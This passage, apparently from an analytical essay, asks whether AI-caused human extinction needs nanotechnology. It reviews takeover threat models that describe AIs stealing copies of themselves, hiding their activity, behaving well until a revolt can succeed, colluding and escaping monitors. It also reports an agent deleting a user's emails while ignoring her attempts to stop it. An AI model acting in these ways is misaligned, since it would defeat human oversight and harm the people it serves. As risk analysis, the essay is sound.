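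It would be unfair to judge his later arguments by that forecast, but Drexler, who knew the subject far better, also gave a date that was much too early. The Nanofactory Collaboration was too optimistic as well. It planned to have commercial nanofactories by 2030, but by 2023, its deadline for the earlier stages, it hadn't completed even the first. This was partly because it had less money than it wanted. Its founders, Freitas and Merkle, haven't entirely dropped the idea. Their *Nanofactory Roadmap* (2006) lists three research plans from 2008 to 2010 that now carry a second date of 2025.

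All these forecasts assumed that people would do the research, so their failure doesn't directly refute a forecast about superintelligence. But the people who knew the calculations best badly underestimated the work that remained once the calculations were done. Yudkowsky and Soares start from many of the same calculations, and their optimism about a short testing phase may be wrong for the same reason.

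Kokotajlo answers that someone in the nineteenth century could have predicted aeroplanes without knowing how to build one. But that person could hardly have predicted the year. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space. A rocket first got there 41 years later, but he could not have worked out from his equation how long it would take.

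Few people have tried to estimate how much work an AI would have to do to develop nanotechnology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop things like molecular nanotechnology "a year or two into this process" of inventing new technology. Epoch finds it plausible that AI will leave human experts far behind once it automates AI research, but doesn't think this settles how long nanotechnology would take, because some technologies are much harder to develop than others.

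Epoch wants researchers to choose a technology, specify the AI they are assuming, and estimate the time and resources needed. They could begin with a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If these could build nanotechnology in a few years, smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, the exercise would at least show which extra abilities the fast forecasts depend on. Epoch knew of only one public example, a study of solar power in an economy with plentiful robot labour, which found that the power system could double in weeks. Nobody seems to have done the same for nanotechnology.

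### What AI has done in laboratories

AI has made the most progress with proteins, where the scenario starts. In 2023 a team led by the biochemist David Baker used an AI program called RFdiffusion to design proteins that would attach to five chosen targets. About 19% of the designs they tested worked, roughly a hundred times the success rate of their earlier method. His group has since used AI to design working enzymes, which is harder because an enzyme has to guide a molecule through every stage of a reaction and then release it.

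A success rate of 19% is excellent if many designs can be tested. If an AI ordered 20 different designs for one part, there would be about a 98% chance that at least one worked. But if a machine needed ten new parts, each with a 19% chance of working, and the AI built it without testing any of them, all ten would work about once in 16 million attempts. At that success rate, the AI would have to test its parts, and then test whether they fit together, before it could use them to build anything else. Better design programs would reduce the number of rounds of testing, but each round would still take as long as making and measuring the proteins.

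AI has had a more mixed record with other materials. In 2021 DeepMind published a version of density functional theory that used a machine-learned approximation. When other researchers tried it on a wider set of compounds, it failed to produce an answer for about 30% of them. AI has done much better at estimating the forces between atoms. Programs trained on many small quantum calculations can now simulate larger groups of atoms with similar accuracy, and scientists can sometimes run simulations on a laptop that used to require a supercomputer. But these programs reproduce the errors in the calculations they were trained on.

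Another DeepMind project, GNoME, shows how much faster AI can design materials than laboratories can make them. It predicted 2.2 million stable crystals, of which 736 matched materials that experimenters elsewhere had already recorded. A robotic laboratory connected with the project then reported making 43 new materials. Another team examined the results and concluded that none were new, because the laboratory had misidentified most of its products and the rest were already known. A chemist can't tell from a list of stable crystals how to make them, and it is surprisingly difficult to check what was made.

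These results come from 2025 or earlier, and AI models have become much better at reasoning since then. A better model might have caught the misidentified crystals, and it would probably choose better experiments. But it wouldn't make a furnace heat up faster or give a laboratory more microscopes. Robots can add capacity where the work is routine, as it often is with proteins. Nobody has a repeatable procedure for placing carbon atoms on diamond, so an AI would have to invent one before automation helped much.

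## Whether extinction by AI depends on nanotechnology

If building molecular machines would take decades of laboratory work, an AI would have reason to look for another way to achieve its goals. Yudkowsky would expect it to find one, since he treats nanotechnology only as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. Without nanotechnology, the extinction argument needs a replacement that can accomplish a lot.

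Killing everyone, taking control and surviving without human industry are separate achievements for an AI. A plague might kill nearly everyone but leave the AI with nobody to run the power stations. A coup might give it control of every government while killing hardly anyone. A self-repairing network of robot factories would end the AI's dependence on people without harming any of them. The molecular machines Yudkowsky describes would do all three at once, which few other methods could.

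Killing everyone would be particularly hard. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond to it in time.

### Human-level AI in large numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) argues that AI could overpower humanity without being superintelligent. He assumes for the sake of argument that people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and considers only whether the systems could succeed. By success he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

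Karnofsky begins his case by pointing out that training a model takes far more computation than running it for a day or a year. He assumes that it takes 10³⁰ calculations to train the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely, and 10¹⁴ calculations per second to run one copy. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year each. That number of copies equals about 6% of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent more computers.

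The number of copies depends on when such an AI arrives. Karnofsky assumed a date around 2036 and noted that a later date would make the number larger, so an earlier one should make it smaller. If training took a thousandth as much computation and each copy needed the same amount to run, there would be about 300,000 copies, roughly the workforce of a very large company. That number could still grow, but people would have more time to notice.

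Karnofsky argues that switching off the computers might also fail, because the AIs could recruit human allies to rent servers and buy property for them, or could deceive a company about what its own servers were doing. They would mostly behave well until they were ready to revolt. He compares them to a population that avoids hopeless attacks on its government but rises up once it might win. People might see warning signs of an AI revolt and still be unable to stop it.

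He also doesn't think people would be safe if they ran only a few human-level AIs, because a single AI that escaped could copy itself onto the many other computers able to run it.

This is a plausible route to control if the AIs are hostile and cooperate, which Karnofsky assumes. It is a less complete route to independence from humans, because three hundred million AIs working remotely can write software and trade shares but can't repair power lines. Karnofsky thinks people may by then have put AI in charge of many robots, because it would be profitable. His route therefore replaces nanotechnology with ordinary robotics, which is much less speculative but takes time to build.

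### A takeover that keeps people alive at first

The story in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book also relies on robots. In SuperSummary's account of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself and runs it in secret. Sable earns and steals money, befriends lonely people, and sabotages rival AI projects. It then causes a pandemic.

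Sable still needs people to keep its computers running, so it seeks a disease that lets it choose whom to save. Patients depend on treatments that only a version of Sable can design quickly enough. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's population has died. As more workers die, companies build more humanoid robots to replace them.

Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable works out how to redesign itself and becomes superintelligent. It then develops molecular machines in about a week. Sable either kills the last people deliberately or kills them as a side effect of its building projects, which boil the oceans.

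The book's takeover therefore happens without nanotechnology, which appears only in the ending. A reader who thinks molecular machines are impossible can still accept everything up to Sable's redesign of itself. In that case, the survivors would live under an AI that no longer needed them, and their future would depend on what it did with the land, water and energy they used.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer the story as a prediction. In *Resources for Part II*, a page of the book's online supplement, they acknowledge that a whole chain of plausible choices soon becomes very unlikely. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the path because many paths lead to it. Another page, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, explains that they chose an "especially slow and comprehensible" takeover because readers would have found a faster one less believable. This is a fair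 defence of the story, but one story can't show how many other paths exist.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, examined some of those paths in a May 2025 report. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

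They tried to prove themselves wrong by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change, which people commonly regard as threats to human existence. They set aside whether an AI would want to do so. They counted the AI as successful only if every human being died, so the collapse of civilisation wasn't enough.

Vermeer's example shows how demanding this standard is. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand survivors, fewer than one person in a million, could eventually revive the species.

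The team concluded that even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed. The team couldn't rule out extinction by disease, though an AI would have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, but industrial production of much more powerful greenhouse gases could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's description of this scenario as a "potential falsification of our hypothesis", although it was unclear what part AI would play in it.

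None of this could happen by accident, according to Vermeer. He says an AI would need to have all of the following:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as factories or weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to support it.

Nanotechnology would help most with the final requirement. An AI that needed human engineers would destroy its own support before it had killed everyone, and the last isolated communities would be the hardest to reach. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes shutting down AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain.

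The report's calculations are useful because they show that a terrible catastrophe can fall far short of extinction. But the team examined known dangers mainly one at a time. The report itself warns, in a passage quoted by The Sociable, that a capable adversary might combine several, and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. A smarter adversary might also use a method the team hadn't considered. Calculating the casualties from three methods can't rule this out, though the possibility isn't evidence that such a method exists.

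### Taking control before killing anyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, objects that RAND asked the wrong question. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), it argues that conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's population.

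Once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked to kill everyone. It could order some people to make weapons and give them a false reason, or it could deprive everyone of what they needed to live. The four capabilities would still matter, but the AI wouldn't need them all at the start. While it still depended on people, it could get them to build its robots and power stations.

This is a serious gap in RAND's argument if the aim is to reassure people about AI. One reader of the reply pointed out that RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods of causing extinction, so the gap isn't really an error in the calculations. The Dutch example also makes control look too easy. The Dutch surrendered to an army that already had soldiers to occupy their country, while an AI would need people or robots to enforce its orders everywhere. Most of Europe's occupied countries also regained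 their freedom within five years.

The reply does show that speed matters less than Yudkowsky's scenario suggests. An AI could prevent people from fighting back by taking away their ability to fight, without killing everyone at the same moment. If people had permanently lost control, they could go extinct centuries later by a method far too slow for an AI still competing with them.

### A careless opponent

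Most takeover stories involve a brilliant AI because they assume that people would defend themselves fairly competently. Ihor Kendiukhov (2026) thinks this assumption is too generous. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) describes AI systems that are only slightly better than people in the relevant fields, and that a competent civilisation would catch and contain.

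Kendiukhov gives examples of past carelessness. At OpenAI, a programming mistake reversed the reward during a training run, so the model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that its trainers had rated worst. The team was asleep and noticed only when the run was over. At Meta, a director of alignment connected an AI agent to her real email account. The agent began deleting her messages and ignored her attempts to stop it, so she had to run to her computer.

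In his scenarios, governments order laboratories to drop safety measures that slow them down, and companies skip other safety measures that add 2% to costs. People might openly help a dangerous AI because they found it exciting, agreed with its aims or expected to profit. The AI wouldn't need to be very good at deceiving people if they already wanted to help. People could also cause a disaster with an AI that isn't misaligned. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that experts worry both about losing control of AI and about people using it to make weapons.

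A reader of Kendiukhov's essay replied that an event that killed everyone looked much less likely without superintelligence. AI research depends on chip factories, electricity and working computer networks, which a careless AI might wreck long before it could kill everyone. The reader imagined an internet so full of scams, viruses and unreliable code that people went back to paper, while chip production mostly stopped and AI stopped improving.

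Incompetent people are easier to harm, but that doesn't make an AI better at maintaining power stations or reaching remote islands. Kendiukhov's examples are therefore better evidence that a moderately capable AI could cause a great disaster than that it could cause human extinction. He still expects superintelligence to kill people if they survive until it is built. He also thinks most of the futures in which people survive include a damaging near miss that makes them more careful.

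### Whether the defenders would keep up

An AI able to build self-copying molecular machines would probably come after other highly capable AIs. Those earlier systems may have helped people secure their computers, detect new diseases sooner and make medicines faster. Other AIs of similar ability may also be helping people defend themselves. A plan that would succeed against the world of 2026 might fail against a world with these defenses.

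Paul Christiano made a related point in his reply to Yudkowsky. He expected that before an AI could decisively overpower humans with nanotechnology, other AIs would either have killed everyone by more mundane means or have greatly advanced human research. If he is right, nanotechnology matters less in either case.

The value of the earlier systems depends on how long people have to use them. A new vaccine or a safer computer system protects nobody until people distribute or install it, which often takes longer than inventing it. In a discussion of *The Problem*, an essay setting out MIRI's views, one reader guessed that three years of working with near-human AI would make a takeover about a third as likely.

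Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that even an enormous effort to prepare probably wouldn't stop a superintelligence. Governments could require laboratories to screen the DNA they make for known dangers, but a laboratory in another country might still make suspicious DNA if it were paid enough. AI could fix many security flaws on the internet, but they think an AI capable of fixing every flaw a superintelligence could exploit would almost certainly be dangerous too. If one route were closed, a superintelligence could look for another.

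This reply is strong if the attacker is far ahead of every defender. It is weaker if the attacker is only slightly ahead, because defenders don't need to close every gap against such an AI and may only need to slow an attack enough to discover it. Vermeer recommends measures that would also help against human attackers, including fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics.

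People can also agree not to make certain things. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. They thought such organisms could do severe harm worldwide and recommended that nobody create them without compelling evidence of safety. Mirror life could be a self-copying danger that needs no diamond or tiny gears, and specialists recognised the danger before anyone had built such an organism. But the recommendation restrains only people who choose to follow it.

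Good AIs might not balance bad ones. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies or countries doesn't help if their AIs have goals unlike people's and are willing to cooperate with one another. The outcome would then depend on how many AIs there are, and what they control, compared with people. Even a government with more AIs than its rivals might find that none of them were on its side.

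AIs can coordinate, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but those agents all came from one company and had been given similar work. AIs with different goals might cooperate to escape human control and then disagree about everything else. One of them might do better by exposing the plot and staying in good standing with people, especially if it expected a stronger AI to cheat it afterwards. Developers can't rely on AIs to expose each other, because AIs trained in similar ways may share faults, and an AI used to monitor others might have the faults it is looking for.

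### Losing control without an attack

People might also lose control even if no AI ever attacks them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, people lose much of their influence.

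A government that gets most of its money by taxing AI companies no longer has to keep its citizens healthy and educated so that they can earn taxable wages. It can also ignore a strike if the strikers do few important jobs. Citizens may still vote, but AI-run companies can use their wealth to lobby for new laws, and citizens may get their political opinions from AI. Losing influence in one area makes it harder for citizens to recover it in another.

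AI could cause human extinction without a sudden jump in ability or a weapon. Each AI could follow its owner's instructions, and each owner could have a sensible reason for using it, such as keeping up with a competitor. People could eventually die because the machines' economy had more valuable uses for the land and energy they needed. In a similar story by Andrew Critch, automated companies gradually use up the Earth's resources.

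Slow change should give people more time to object, but there may never be an obvious moment to do so. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, asks in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) how people would know that they were starting to lose their ability to shape the future. People don't lose control of the economy when one bank lets AI decide on loans, but if companies kept handing over decisions, it would be hard to say which one had gone too far.

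AI that served its users' interests might help them resist losing influence. It could explain how a new law would weaken them, or help them negotiate an agreement that no company could reach alone. Before workers lose their bargaining power, governments could also give everyone a share of the wealth that AI produces. The slow route leads to extinction only if such remedies fail for a long time and the machines' economy then leaves people with too little to live on. People are considerably more likely to lose influence than to go extinct this way.

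### What removing one route does to the total

Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology has a 10% chance of giving AI a way to cause extinction and that all other routes together have a 30% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that neither works is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, so the chance that at least one works is 37%, compared with 30% without nanotechnology.

The loss is small because most of the danger in these numbers comes from the other routes. Someone who assigned 30% to nanotechnology and 10% to everything else would also start at 37%, but their estimate would fall to 10% without nanotechnology. Whether nanotechnology is dispensable therefore depends on how good the alternatives are, not just how many there are.

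The chances probably aren't independent either. Every hostile takeover needs an AI that wants to do harm or doesn't care about it, and poor security would help with almost any method. An AI clever enough to develop molecular machines would probably be good at persuasion and hacking too. The table keeps the chances at 10% and 30% but changes how they are related:

| Relationship between nanotechnology and the other routes | Chance that at least one works | Chance without nanotechnology |
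|---|---|---|
| They never work in the same circumstances | 40% | 30% |
| They are independent | 37% | 30% |
| Both require a hostile AI, which has a 50% chance of existing, but are otherwise independent | 34% | 30% |
| Nanotechnology works only where another route would work anyway | 30% | 30% |

With these numbers, removing nanotechnology lowers the total by zero to ten percentage points. The reduction is smaller the more the routes depend on the same conditions.

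Whether the 30% should change also depends on why someone rejects nanotechnology. Someone who rejects it because tools for building with diamond stick to one another can keep the 30%, since that problem doesn't affect persuasion or robots. But if the reason is that experiments are slow and hard to hide, they should probably lower the 30% too, because an AI would also need time, materials and a good deal of secrecy to design new weapons or build an industry that could run without people.
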